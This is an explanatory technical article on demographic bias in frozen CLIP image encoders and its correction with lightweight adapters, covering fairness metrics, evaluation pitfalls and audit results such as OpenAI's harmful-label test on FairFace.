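# Demographic bias in frozen CLIP image encoders and its correction with lightweight adapters

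## How CLIP classifies images and what can be added to a frozen encoder

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns the text into an embedding of the same length. The more closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, the better the match. Many people build image classifiers by keeping the trained image encoder's weights fixed ("frozen") and adding something small on top.

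Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and warned that the models learn many social biases because their training material came unfiltered from the internet. A classifier that uses CLIP's embeddings can inherit these biases and treat people differently by gender, race or age. These are protected attributes, characteristics on which a prediction should not improperly depend. Since 2022 researchers have tried to correct the problem without changing the encoder by training an adapter, a small network that transforms the embedding before a classifier uses it.

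### Training on captions

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. They searched with a list of 500,000 queries, starting from common words in English Wikipedia. They kept up to 20,000 pairs per query to balance the data across queries, but did not balance it by who appears in the images.

CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict each caption word for word. This is hard because many different captions would suit the same image. The network learned to recognise everyday object classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words a caption contains, not their order. The developers then switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to images, which made training another four times more efficient.

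The matching works on batches of N images with their N captions, where N is 32,768. Each encoder produces N embeddings, and the training program compares every image with every text, which gives N² scores. Only N of those belong to true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score high and the other N² − N score low. The score is the cosine similarity between an image embedding u and a text embedding v:

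cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length plays no part. To turn the scores into probabilities, CLIP divides them by a number τ, the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of them all:

p(text j | image i) = exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(uᵢ, vₖ)/τ)

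The training loss is the average of two negative log probabilities, that of the right text given an image and that of the right image given a text. When τ is small, a slight difference in cosine similarity changes these probabilities a lot. CLIP learns τ during training, starting from 0.07, and τ cannot fall below 0.01. The encoder can lower the loss by using anything in an image that helps match it to its caption, which can include the apparent gender or age of the person shown.

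CLIP is a family of models. Some of its image encoders are ResNets, an older convolutional design, and others are Vision Transformers (ViTs). The embeddings are 1,024 numbers long for ResNet-50, 512 for ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, and 768 for ViT-L/14. Findings about bias in one version often don't match those in another, so the version matters when interpreting any reported figure.

### Three ways to classify with a frozen embedding

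Suppose the frozen encoder has turned an image into u, a list of D numbers, and the task is to choose among C classes.

A **zero-shot classifier** needs no training on the task. Its builder writes a short text for each class, the text encoder turns these into embeddings v₁ to v_C, and the image goes to the class with the most similar text:

predicted class = the c for which cos(u, v_c) is largest

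CLIP's accuracy depends on how the text is worded. A class name alone can be ambiguous (ImageNet, a standard set of object photographs, includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes), and web captions are seldom a single word. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the class name alone, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points.

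A **linear probe** drops the texts and learns the classes from labelled examples. It has a table of weights W with one row of D numbers per class:

scores = W · u

A linear probe predicts the class with the highest score. Ordinary training chooses its weight matrix W to minimise average error over the training set. The zero-shot classifier is also linear, but each row of its weight matrix is the text encoder's embedding of a class description, scaled to length one.

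Papers use the term "probe" for classifiers trained on different encoder outputs. For the ViT versions, Radford and colleagues trained their probes on the output one step before the final embedding, which for ViT-L/14 has 1,024 numbers instead of 768. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, trained theirs on the same u that the zero-shot classifier uses. Only the second setup gives the probe and the zero-shot classifier the same information.

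An **adapter** keeps the class texts and changes the image embedding instead. The usual form is a bottleneck of two layers:

a(u) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · u)

W₁ squeezes the D numbers down to a smaller number H, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and W₂ expands the result back to D numbers. The classifier then compares a(u) with v₁ to v_C exactly as in the zero-shot case. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, brought this design to CLIP from language models, where adapters sit inside every layer of the network; theirs comes only after the last one. They worried that even so small a network would overfit a handful of examples, so they blended its output with the original embedding:

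u* = α · a(u) + (1 − α) · u

With α at zero the original CLIP comes back unchanged. Zhang and Ré use the adapter's output without the blend. Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, who designed their adapter to remove demographic information, write it as a learned correction R(u) on top of the original:

u* = u + R(u)

Here R is a single linear layer with no bottleneck. Most debiasing adapters change only the image features, but some general-purpose adapters also change the text features. The adapter in *Multi-Modal Adapter for Vision-Language Models* (Seputis, Mihailov and colleagues, 2024) combines image and text features in an attention layer and corrects both.

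The three classifiers make different demands. The weight counts below are for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

| | Labels | Trained parameters | Access to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | None, only class names | None | Image embeddings; text encoder, once per class |
| Linear probe | The class of each training image | C × D: 2,048 weights for two classes | Image embeddings |
| Adapter | The class of each training image, its protected attributes, or both, depending on the training objective | About 2 × D × H, whatever the number of classes: 263,424 in Zhang and Ré | Image embeddings; text encoder, once per class |

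The adapter of Zhang and Ré is about 1% of the size of a standard ResNet-50. Whether it is also smaller than the probe depends on the number of classes. It is more than a hundred times larger than a probe for two classes, but smaller than one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which would have about a million weights.

### One photograph, three classifiers

Take a photograph of a blond man and two class texts, "a photo of a person with blond hair" and "a photo of a person with dark hair". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers; let these have two. The values are invented:

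- blond text: (1, 0)
- dark text: (0, 1)
- photograph: u = (0.6, 0.8)

All three vectors have length one, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product. The photograph scores 0.6 with the blond text and 0.8 with the dark text, so the **zero-shot classifier** wrongly labels the man dark-haired. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives that label a probability of 88%. At 0.01, the lowest temperature CLIP allows, the probability would be almost 100%.

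Suppose a **linear probe** trained on labelled photographs has the weights (3, −1) for blond and (−1, 1) for dark. The blond score is 3 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.0 and the dark score is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so the probe correctly classifies the man as blond.

The **adapter** in this example adds a correction to u and has a bottleneck of a single number. Without adding u, an adapter this narrow would put every image on one line, and no classifier could tell them apart. With W₁ = (2, −1) and W₂ = (1, −1), the first layer gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The second layer turns it into the correction (0.4, −0.4), so the new embedding is (1.0, 0.4). Its cosine is 0.93 with the blond text and 0.37 with the dark text, so the adapter classifies the man correctly too.

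ReLU lets the adapter move the first photograph's embedding without moving every other one. A second photograph, of a dark-haired woman, has its embedding at (0.28, 0.96). The first layer gives 0.56 − 0.96 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the embedding stays where it was, correctly nearest to the dark text.

Both trained classifiers fixed the same mistake, but the probe shifted the boundary between the classes, while the adapter shifted the photograph's embedding. The adapter therefore also changes how the photograph compares with every other text. For example, a text on an unrelated subject at (0.6, 0.8) had a cosine of 1 with the man's photograph before the shift and has a cosine of 0.85 after it. An adapter can thus damage zero-shot tasks it was not meant to affect. A probe avoids this because it leaves the embedding unchanged, but it doesn't help with classes outside its list.

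### How much training helps, and why people freeze the encoder

With plenty of labelled data, training a classifier on CLIP's features improves accuracy. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues measured 76.2% accuracy for their best CLIP model (ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution) as a zero-shot classifier and 85.4% with a linear probe. On seven other collections of photographs, sketches and video frames, however, the probe's average accuracy was slightly lower than the zero-shot classifier's.

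With few labels, the probe can do worse than zero-shot classification, because it has to learn from examples what the class texts already provide. Gao and colleagues tested this with the ResNet-50 version, and with one or two labelled images per class the probe barely reached zero-shot accuracy. Their adapter, which starts from the class texts, beat both on all eleven datasets, and on ImageNet with one image per class it led the probe by 37 points. They tried several values of α on each dataset and reported the best result, which probably makes the adapter look better than it is. All of these results are averages over the whole test set, and an average can rise while accuracy for a small group falls.

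Retraining the whole encoder would usually give even higher accuracy, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge, but freezing it saves computation. Their largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, and although fine-tuning needs far less than that, each training step still has to run through the entire network. Gao and colleagues add that a model with so many parameters overfits when examples are scarce. Retraining is also sometimes impossible because, as Zhang and Ré point out, many users can access large models only through a commercial interface that returns just embeddings. Stored embeddings are enough to train a probe or an adapter without running the encoder again.

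An add-on cannot recover information about an image from u if the encoder did not capture it. Zhang and Ré acknowledge this limitation of their own method and expect it to matter most when the new task's images look very different from those CLIP was trained on.

### The test datasets and their labels

Six datasets recur in work on bias in CLIP. One of them, ImageNet, has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, mostly of everyday objects rather than people. Researchers use it to check whether a debiased model keeps its general zero-shot accuracy.

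*FairFace* (2019), by Kärkkäinen and Joo, contains 108,501 face images, mainly from the photo site Flickr, divided roughly equally among seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. It is still a standard choice, used for example in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of vision-language models. UTKFace is a smaller set of 23,708 cropped faces labeled with age, binary gender and one of five race groups. CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), has about 200,000 pictures of some 10,000 celebrities. Each picture is labeled with forty yes-or-no attributes, including "Male" and "Blond Hair", but not with race.

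A cropped face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. Seth and colleagues therefore built PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association), which pairs 4,934 web images of people in 24 settings, such as a laboratory or a kitchen, with flattering and unflattering captions. *FACET* (2023), by Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, contains 32,000 images of 50,000 people, sorted into 52 classes that are mostly occupations and pastimes. Its terms forbid training on it, so researchers can use it only to test adapters.

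Hardly any of these labels come from the people in the pictures. For FairFace, three online workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and a label was kept if at least two of them agreed. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the images where its predictions differed from them. They treat Latino as a race that one can judge from a face, which is open to dispute, and they dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. A professional labelling company labelled CelebA. Gender has two values in FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA and PATA.

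For FACET, Gustafson and colleagues instead had annotators record "perceived gender presentation", with an option outside the binary. They reasoned that nobody can determine gender from an image alone. They left out race, which they do not consider visually salient, and had three annotators per person rate skin tone on a ten-step scale. So when a study finds that CLIP treats women or Black people differently, it has nearly always measured how CLIP treats people whom annotators perceived as women or Black.

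## What demographic bias means and how it is measured

Studies of CLIP use the word "bias" for at least four different findings:

- The embedding reveals a protected attribute. Someone who has only the embedding can work out whether the photograph shows a man or a woman.
- A classifier's output depends on the attribute. It labels men "doctor" more often than women, for example.
- Neutral words match one group more closely. A search for "a photo of a smart person" returns mostly men.
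- Accuracy differs between groups. The classifier recognises blond women more reliably than blond men.

A model can reveal gender in its embeddings and have none of the other three problems.

### Why a revealing embedding need not give biased results

Researchers test whether an embedding reveals an attribute by freezing the encoder and training a linear probe to predict the attribute from the embedding. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) applied this test to a chest X-ray model. On 480 X-rays, the probe predicted patients' sex, age and race better than three experienced radiologists did. This shows that a probe can extract demographic information from the embeddings, but a classifier trained for another task may not use that information.

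Suppose embeddings have two numbers, one for gender and one for glasses (the values are invented):

- man with glasses: (0.6, 0.8)
- woman with glasses: (−0.6, 0.8)
- man without glasses: (0.6, −0.8)
- woman without glasses: (−0.6, −0.8)

In this example, the four kinds of photograph are equally common, and the sign of the first number identifies each person's gender. The text "a person with glasses" is at (0, 1) and "a person without glasses" is at (0, −1). Every photograph of a person with glasses has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct text, whatever the person's gender. The zero-shot classifier therefore makes no mistakes, labels half the men and half the women "glasses", and ranks the two genders equally in a search.

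If the text "a smart person" lies at (0.6, 0.8), however, men with glasses score 1.0, women with glasses 0.28, men without glasses −0.28 and women without glasses −1.0, so the top quarter of the results are all men. The image embeddings haven't changed, but this text has a component along the gender direction, which the glasses texts lacked.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, make the same point about neural networks that detect disease. They note that two unrelated tasks can even share all their features, as long as each task weights them differently. By contrast, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) finds age, race and sex encoded in the frozen features of disease classifiers for X-rays, eye images and skin images, and argues that this encoding leads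 to unequal performance. The two positions are compatible. An embedding that reveals race lets a classifier use race, but whether a given classifier does so has to be tested on its outputs.

### Measures for classifiers

Write A for the protected attribute, Y for the true class and Ŷ for the predicted class, where 1 means that the person has some trait. The **demographic parity difference** compares how often two groups, a and b, receive the prediction:

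demographic parity difference = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)|

This measure does not depend on the true class. When there are more than two groups, *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) uses the largest difference between any two of them.

The **equalized odds difference** does use the true class. It compares the groups' true-positive rates (the share of people with the trait whom the classifier finds) and their false-positive rates (the share of people without it whom the classifier wrongly labels):

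true-positive gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)|

false-positive gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)|

The two gaps can be reported as a single figure, either the larger gap, as in the examples below, or their average, as in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026). Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. Parity can rule out a classifier that is always right, and a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched.

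If 60 of the 100 people in group a have the trait and 30 of the 100 people in group b do, a perfect classifier labels exactly those people, so its parity difference is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 0% in both groups, so its equalized odds difference is 0.

Suppose the classifier instead achieves parity by labelling 45 people in each group positive, as accurately as possible. It misses 15 people in group a and wrongly labels 15 in group b. The parity difference is zero, but the true-positive rates are 75% in group a and 100% in group b, and the false-positive rates are 0% and 21%, so the equalized odds difference is 0.25. Any classifier with perfect parity here makes at least 30 mistakes among the 200 people, whatever common rate it uses. This matters for adapters that try to remove demographic information, because if an embedding held no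 trace of the attribute, every classifier built on it would have a parity difference of zero and so make at least 30 mistakes here too.

**Worst-group accuracy** and the **accuracy gap** come from research on classifiers that fail on rare combinations. The groups are usually combinations of attribute and true class, such as blond men:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of the groups' accuracies

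accuracy gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

If blond men appear in 1% of the test photographs, and the classifier gets all of those photographs wrong and all the others right, its average accuracy is 99% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Its accuracy gap, the difference between the two, is 99 percentage points.

For a task with two classes, these measures are stricter than equalized odds. If all four groups have the same accuracy, the equalized odds difference must be zero, but the reverse isn't true. A classifier that correctly classifies 70% of blond people and 95% of dark-haired people, with the same rates for men and women, has an equalized odds difference of zero but a worst-group accuracy of only 70%. Some papers define groups by the attribute alone. In one such paper, Tan and colleagues use "gap" to mean the difference in accuracy between two of these groups, so it isn't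 comparable to the accuracy gap defined here.

### Measures for image search

A photograph of a face doesn't show whether the person is smart, so the accuracy of a search for "a smart person" can't be measured. Researchers instead look at which demographic groups appear in the results. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) applied two measures to CLIP that *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) had used for LinkedIn's job-candidate search tool.

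For each group, **MaxSkew@k** divides its share of the top k results, p, by its desired share, d. It then takes the logarithm and keeps the largest value:

MaxSkew@k = max over groups a of ln(p_a / d_a)

If 70 of the top 100 matches are men in an evenly mixed set, and the desired mix is also even, the skew is ln(0.7/0.5), about 0.34, for men and ln(0.3/0.5), about −0.51, for women. MaxSkew@100 is the larger value, 0.34. Ali and colleagues drop the minus sign before taking the maximum, so their version of Skew would be 0.51 for the same results.

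MaxSkew has several traps:

- **The number of groups changes the scale.** With an even target, the highest possible value is ln 2 (0.69) for two genders and ln 7 (1.95) for FairFace's seven race groups. Berg and colleagues measured 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race with CLIP ViT-B/16 on FairFace at k = 1,000, and concluded that the racial bias was more than twice the gender bias. As a share of the possible maximum, though, the gender figure is slightly higher.
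- **Someone has to choose the desired mix.** Geyik and colleagues allow it to come from a baseline population, a law or a voluntary commitment. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) gives every group an equal share. That suits FairFace, which is roughly balanced. In the version of FACET that Tan and colleagues use, 76% of the people are men, so even a ranking that ignored gender would have a MaxSkew of about 0.42.
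- **Chance pushes it up.** MaxSkew can't be negative. If one draws ten images at random from a large, evenly mixed set, about three draws in four will not be split five to five, and each of those has a MaxSkew@10 of at least 0.18.

MaxSkew also ignores the order within the top k. **NDKL** (normalized discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence) goes down the list and compares the group mix at every depth i, written Dᵢ, with the desired mix D:

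NDKL = (1/Z) · Σᵢ KL(Dᵢ ‖ D) / log₂(i + 1)

KL(Dᵢ ‖ D) = Σₐ Dᵢ(a) · ln(Dᵢ(a) / D(a))

The KL term is zero when the two mixes are the same. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives the top of the list more weight, and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(i + 1).

For four results in the order man, man, woman, woman and an even target, the KL terms at the four depths are 0.69, 0.69, 0.06 and 0, with weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. NDKL is therefore about 0.45. For man, woman, man, woman it is 0.28. MaxSkew@4 is zero for both lists. Even the alternating list doesn't reach an NDKL of zero, because its first result must be a man or a woman. As Geyik and colleagues point out, NDKL is harder to interpret than skew and doesn't show which group is favored. For example, swapping the men and women in either list leaves NDKL unchanged.

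Berg and colleagues also tried an older measure, the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how similar two sets of concepts are to two groups. It proved too unstable for CLIP. The gender result had opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace, and a small change in the query's wording could also reverse the sign.

The choice of words also matters for the ranking measures. Berg and colleagues used adjectives such as "good", "lazy" and "criminal" and left out pairs such as "happy/sad" and "beautiful/handsome", which are associated with facial expressions or with one gender. They accept that some searches, such as one for 19th-century dockworkers, should return an uneven mix, and they acknowledge that deciding which words should be neutral is a value judgement. Averaging signed differences over words can hide bias, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Ali and colleagues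 give the example of a search engine that returns mostly women for "home-maker" and mostly men for "technician".

### Matching the measure to the task

Ali and colleagues propose choosing the measure by the task and its purpose. When people would agree on the right label, as with glasses, they compare true-positive rates, because a classifier should be equally likely to detect the trait in people who have it, whatever their group. Equalized odds also compares false-positive rates, and worst-group accuracy shows whether the classifier performs badly for any group. When a picture can't show which label is right, as with "criminal" and "innocent person", they use demographic parity.

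For image search, the right measure depends on what the results are for. A university that wants pictures of scientists for a recruitment brochure may want to show a range of people, which MaxSkew or NDKL can measure with an even target. If the aim is to give every person in the collection the same chance of appearing, parity is the better measure. The two aims conflict when the collection is uneven. Suppose it contains 800 male and 200 female scientists, and a search returns 100 of them. An even mix would include about 6% of the men and 25% of the women. Equal chances would mean 80 men and 20 women, which gives a MaxSkew of 0.47 against the even target.

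Low bias in classification doesn't guarantee low bias in search. A zero-shot classifier compares each image with two or more texts, whereas a search compares many images with one text. Suppose men's photographs score 0.02 higher than women's with both "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse". The advantage doesn't affect the classifier's choice between the two labels, which depends only on the difference between an image's two scores, but it moves men up the results when someone searches for either text.

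Equal average scores don't guarantee balanced search results. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and their scores for some text follow bell curves with the same average, but the men's spread is 20% wider. A classifier that accepts everyone above the average accepts half of each group. But among people who score more than two of the women's standard deviations above the average, about 68% are men. Ali and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in CLIP ViT-B/16 after applying fair PCA, a method that removes the directions in the embedding that correlate with a protected attribute. For most queries, the groups' average similarities no longer differed significantly, but other methods sometimes gave more balanced search results.

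Measures can disagree within classification too. Tan and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-18 that they had trained for the task of recognising wavy hair in CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute:

| | CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | Trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.1% | 86.6% |
| Difference in accuracy between men and women | 16.0 points | 6.8 points |
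| Demographic parity difference | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Equalized odds difference (average of the two gaps) | 0.16 | 0.18 |

CLIP looks worse on accuracy but better on demographic parity. This is probably because CelebA's annotators labelled women as wavy-haired more often than men, so a more accurate classifier reproduces more of that difference.

Fairness metrics mean little without accuracy, because a useless classifier can still score well on them. Tan and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 to classify whether a person's face was visible in FACET images. Its accuracy was only 33%, yet its parity and equalized odds differences between men and women were both about 0.01, which suggests that it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

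### How evaluation choices changed the results for CLIP ViT-B/32

Even after choosing a measure, researchers have to make other choices that can change or reverse the result. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) tested this with zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*. They used two collections of everyday photographs, Visual Genome and MS-COCO, in which one image can show many objects. For each object, they used CLIP to separate the images that contained it from those that didn't. They then compared the results for images of men and women, using existing labels and captions with words such as "man" or "girl" to assign gender.

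The baseline followed earlier studies and covered 364 concepts in Visual Genome and 72 in MS-COCO, each with at least 50 images per gender. The main measure was average precision, which is high when ranking all images by their score for a concept puts those that contain the object first. The average over all concepts did not differ significantly between men and women.

Precision is the share of the images labelled positive that really are positive, and it depends on how common the object is:

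precision = α · TPR / (α · TPR + (1 − α) · FPR)

Here α is the share of images that contain the object, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose CLIP has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% for umbrellas in both groups. If half of the women's images and a tenth of the men's contain an umbrella, precision is 89% for women and 47% for men, even though CLIP's error rates are the same for both groups.

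Hall and colleagues removed this effect by sampling one positive image for every five negative ones, for each concept and gender. CLIP had seemed to recognise umbrellas, dresses and hair better in images of women, but with this sampling, the difference shrank or disappeared. For earrings and helmets, the difference reversed. Averaged over all concepts, CLIP now did better on images of men in both collections. Similarly, Glocker and colleagues found that differences in error rates between groups on chest X-rays partly disappeared once they corrected the test sets for differences in the patient population and in how common each disease was.

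True-positive and false-positive rates depend much less on how common an object is, but they require a threshold above which a score counts as a "yes", and CLIP has no natural threshold. Hall and colleagues set aside 20% of the images and chose the threshold for each concept that gave the best F1 score, which balances precision against the true-positive rate. This made the results sensitive to which images they included. When they left out images in which the labelled person was very small, the gender differences in the true-positive rate for "base" and the false-positive rate for "lace" grew, they suspect because the thresholds had shifted. Some of the "mothers" in Visual Genome were actually animals, and removing such labels shrank the gender difference for bears.

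Hall and colleagues recommend reporting each concept separately, since an overall figure can hide large differences in opposite directions. But some of the differences that remained after their corrections may come from the labels. The label "base" often meant a baseball base in images of men and the bottom part of an object in images of women. The annotators had also labelled hair ties as neckties much more often in images of women. If CLIP correctly finds no necktie in such an image, the measured gender gap still grows.

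## How bias in the image encoder reaches zero-shot predictions

A zero-shot classifier has no training of its own, so any difference in how it treats men and women must come from the image embeddings, the text embeddings or the choice of class texts. The image embeddings matter most here because most adapters change them.

### Gender and race in the embeddings

A nearest-neighbour test is a simple way to check whether embeddings reveal an attribute. It assigns a photograph the label of the labelled photographs with the most similar embeddings. Because it involves no training, it works only if photographs of the same group already lie close together. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this test to CLIP embeddings of the Chicago Face Database, which they used as 597 portraits of people who stated their own gender and race. The portraits clustered by both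 attributes. On gender, the results agreed closely with those of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service.

Even a heavily compressed CLIP embedding is enough to predict gender. In *Deep Multi-Modal Structural Equations For Causal Effect Estimation With Unstructured Proxies* (2022), a small neural network predicted gender with 94% accuracy and ethnicity with 58% from only the five directions in which CLIP's embeddings varied most. With 50 directions, the figures rose to 95% and 77%. The test set had only about 100 photographs, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that gender is one of the main ways in which CLIP's embeddings of people differ, while ethnicity is spread over more directions. Radford and colleagues also used FairFace to train a linear classifier to predict such attributes from CLIP's features.

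Image embeddings may contain demographic information that a nearest-neighbour test fails to detect. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that, for several CLIP-style models trained on chest X-rays, nearest neighbours predicted patients' race barely better than chance. A linear probe also failed for some of the models, but a small neural network could still predict race. An adapter could therefore pass a simple test of whether it has removed demographic information, even though a stronger classifier can recover it.

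*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) varied one attribute at a time in synthetic faces and found that unprotected attributes, such as facial expression, shifted the CLIP embedding about as much as age, race or gender did. In ordinary photographs, a measured difference between men and women may therefore partly be a difference in how often they smile.

### What the web data contribute

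OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs that it used to train CLIP, so researchers study public collections instead. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers describe 35,347 people in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned web images. The workers perceived 64% of the people as men and 63% as White. They labelled 13,651 people as White men and 823 as Black women. Of the men, 27% were doing sports and 21% were posing, compared with 5% and 43% of the women. With data like these, an encoder can match more captions correctly if it places photographs of men nearer to texts about sports, even when the photographs have nothing to do with sports.

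A group's share of the data doesn't determine how well CLIP handles it. Garcia and colleagues had a pretrained CLIP model rank the captions of their validation images by similarity to each image. The correct caption came first for 44% of images of babies and children but only 27% of images of adults, although adults were far more common. The rates for men (32%) and women (31%) were close. The rate was slightly higher for darker skin (31%) than for lighter skin (30%). Garcia and colleagues suggest that people tend to mention skin tone in a caption only when it is dark, which would make those captions easier to match.

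OpenAI's CLIP also influences newer CLIP models through their training data. LAION and DataComp, two large public collections of web images and captions, were both filtered by using OpenAI's CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption and dropping the pairs below a threshold. In DataComp, this removed 70% of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Hong and colleagues audited the filter and found that it was more likely to drop data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. Some groups already rare in the pool lost a larger share of their data than common ones.

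### OpenAI's audit with harmful labels

OpenAI ran the first detailed test of how encoder bias affects zero-shot predictions. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 assign each of 10,000 FairFace images to one of 21 classes. Fourteen classes covered every combination of FairFace's seven races and two genders. Three others were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

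| FairFace race label | Crime-related class | Non-human class |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP put Black people into the non-human classes almost twice as often as any other group. But it put White people into the crime-related classes most often, and men (16.5%) more often than women (9.8%).

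These rates don't directly measure how strongly CLIP associates a group with crime. CLIP assigns a face to a crime-related class only if that class's text matches the face better than all fourteen demographic texts do, so the rates also depend on how well the correct demographic text fits. Captions seldom mention that someone is White, so a text such as "White man" may match White faces only weakly and more often score below "criminal". If "East Asian woman" matches the faces of East Asian women strongly, the harmful texts will rarely score higher for them. This explanation would account for a pattern that doesn't follow familiar stereotypes, but the audit didn't test it.

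The results for age show how much the list of classes matters. CLIP was most likely to put people under 20 in a harmful class, giving about 18% of them a crime-related label and 14% a non-human one. Agarwal and colleagues then added the class "child" without changing the encoder or the image embeddings. The share of 10- to 19-year-olds in any harmful class fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties barely changed (13.9% to 13.4%). CLIP had labelled many young faces "thief" or "animal" because no class on the list described them better.

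The cut-off for accepting a label also affects which labels appear. In a second test, Agarwal and colleagues had the same model label photographs of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations, and recorded every label above a minimum probability. With a minimum of 4%, the top labels for both genders were words such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a minimum of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. When they instead used the combined labels that three commercial image-recognition services had returned for the photographs, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and words about hair more often to women.

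This makes an adapter hard to certify. Its developer tests it with a list of classes, but anyone who uses the corrected embeddings can write a new list, and a bias may return with a label the developer never tried.

### Encoder size, amount of data and source of data

After OpenAI audited one model, later studies compared many to find out which training choices increase or reduce the bias. If larger models or more data reliably reduced it, people could switch encoders instead of training adapters.

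*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares CLIP models that differ in the size of the image encoder (ViT-B/32 or the larger ViT-L/14), the number of training pairs (400 million or 2 billion) and the source of those pairs (OpenAI's private collection or LAION). The LAION models come from OpenCLIP, a project that trains open versions of CLIP. The test images came from FairFace and PATA, and one of the tests again used crime-related and non-human texts. The paper measures the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another "criminal", the gap is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. The paper calls this "Max Skew", but it isn't the MaxSkew@k used for image search. For race, the paper averages the gap over all pairs of groups.

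| Encoder | Training data | Gender gap, FairFace | Gender gap, PATA | Race gap, FairFace | Race gap, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
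| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The larger encoder has a much smaller gender gap than the smaller encoder when both are trained on OpenAI's data, but a much larger one when both are trained on 400 million LAION pairs. More LAION data widened most of the gaps, though the gender gap for ViT-L/14 on PATA fell from 3.10 to 1.24. The source of the data clearly matters, as the paper's title claims, but neither source is consistently better. The paper's abstract and text contradict each other on which source gives the smaller gender gap, and in the table it depends on the encoder and the test set.

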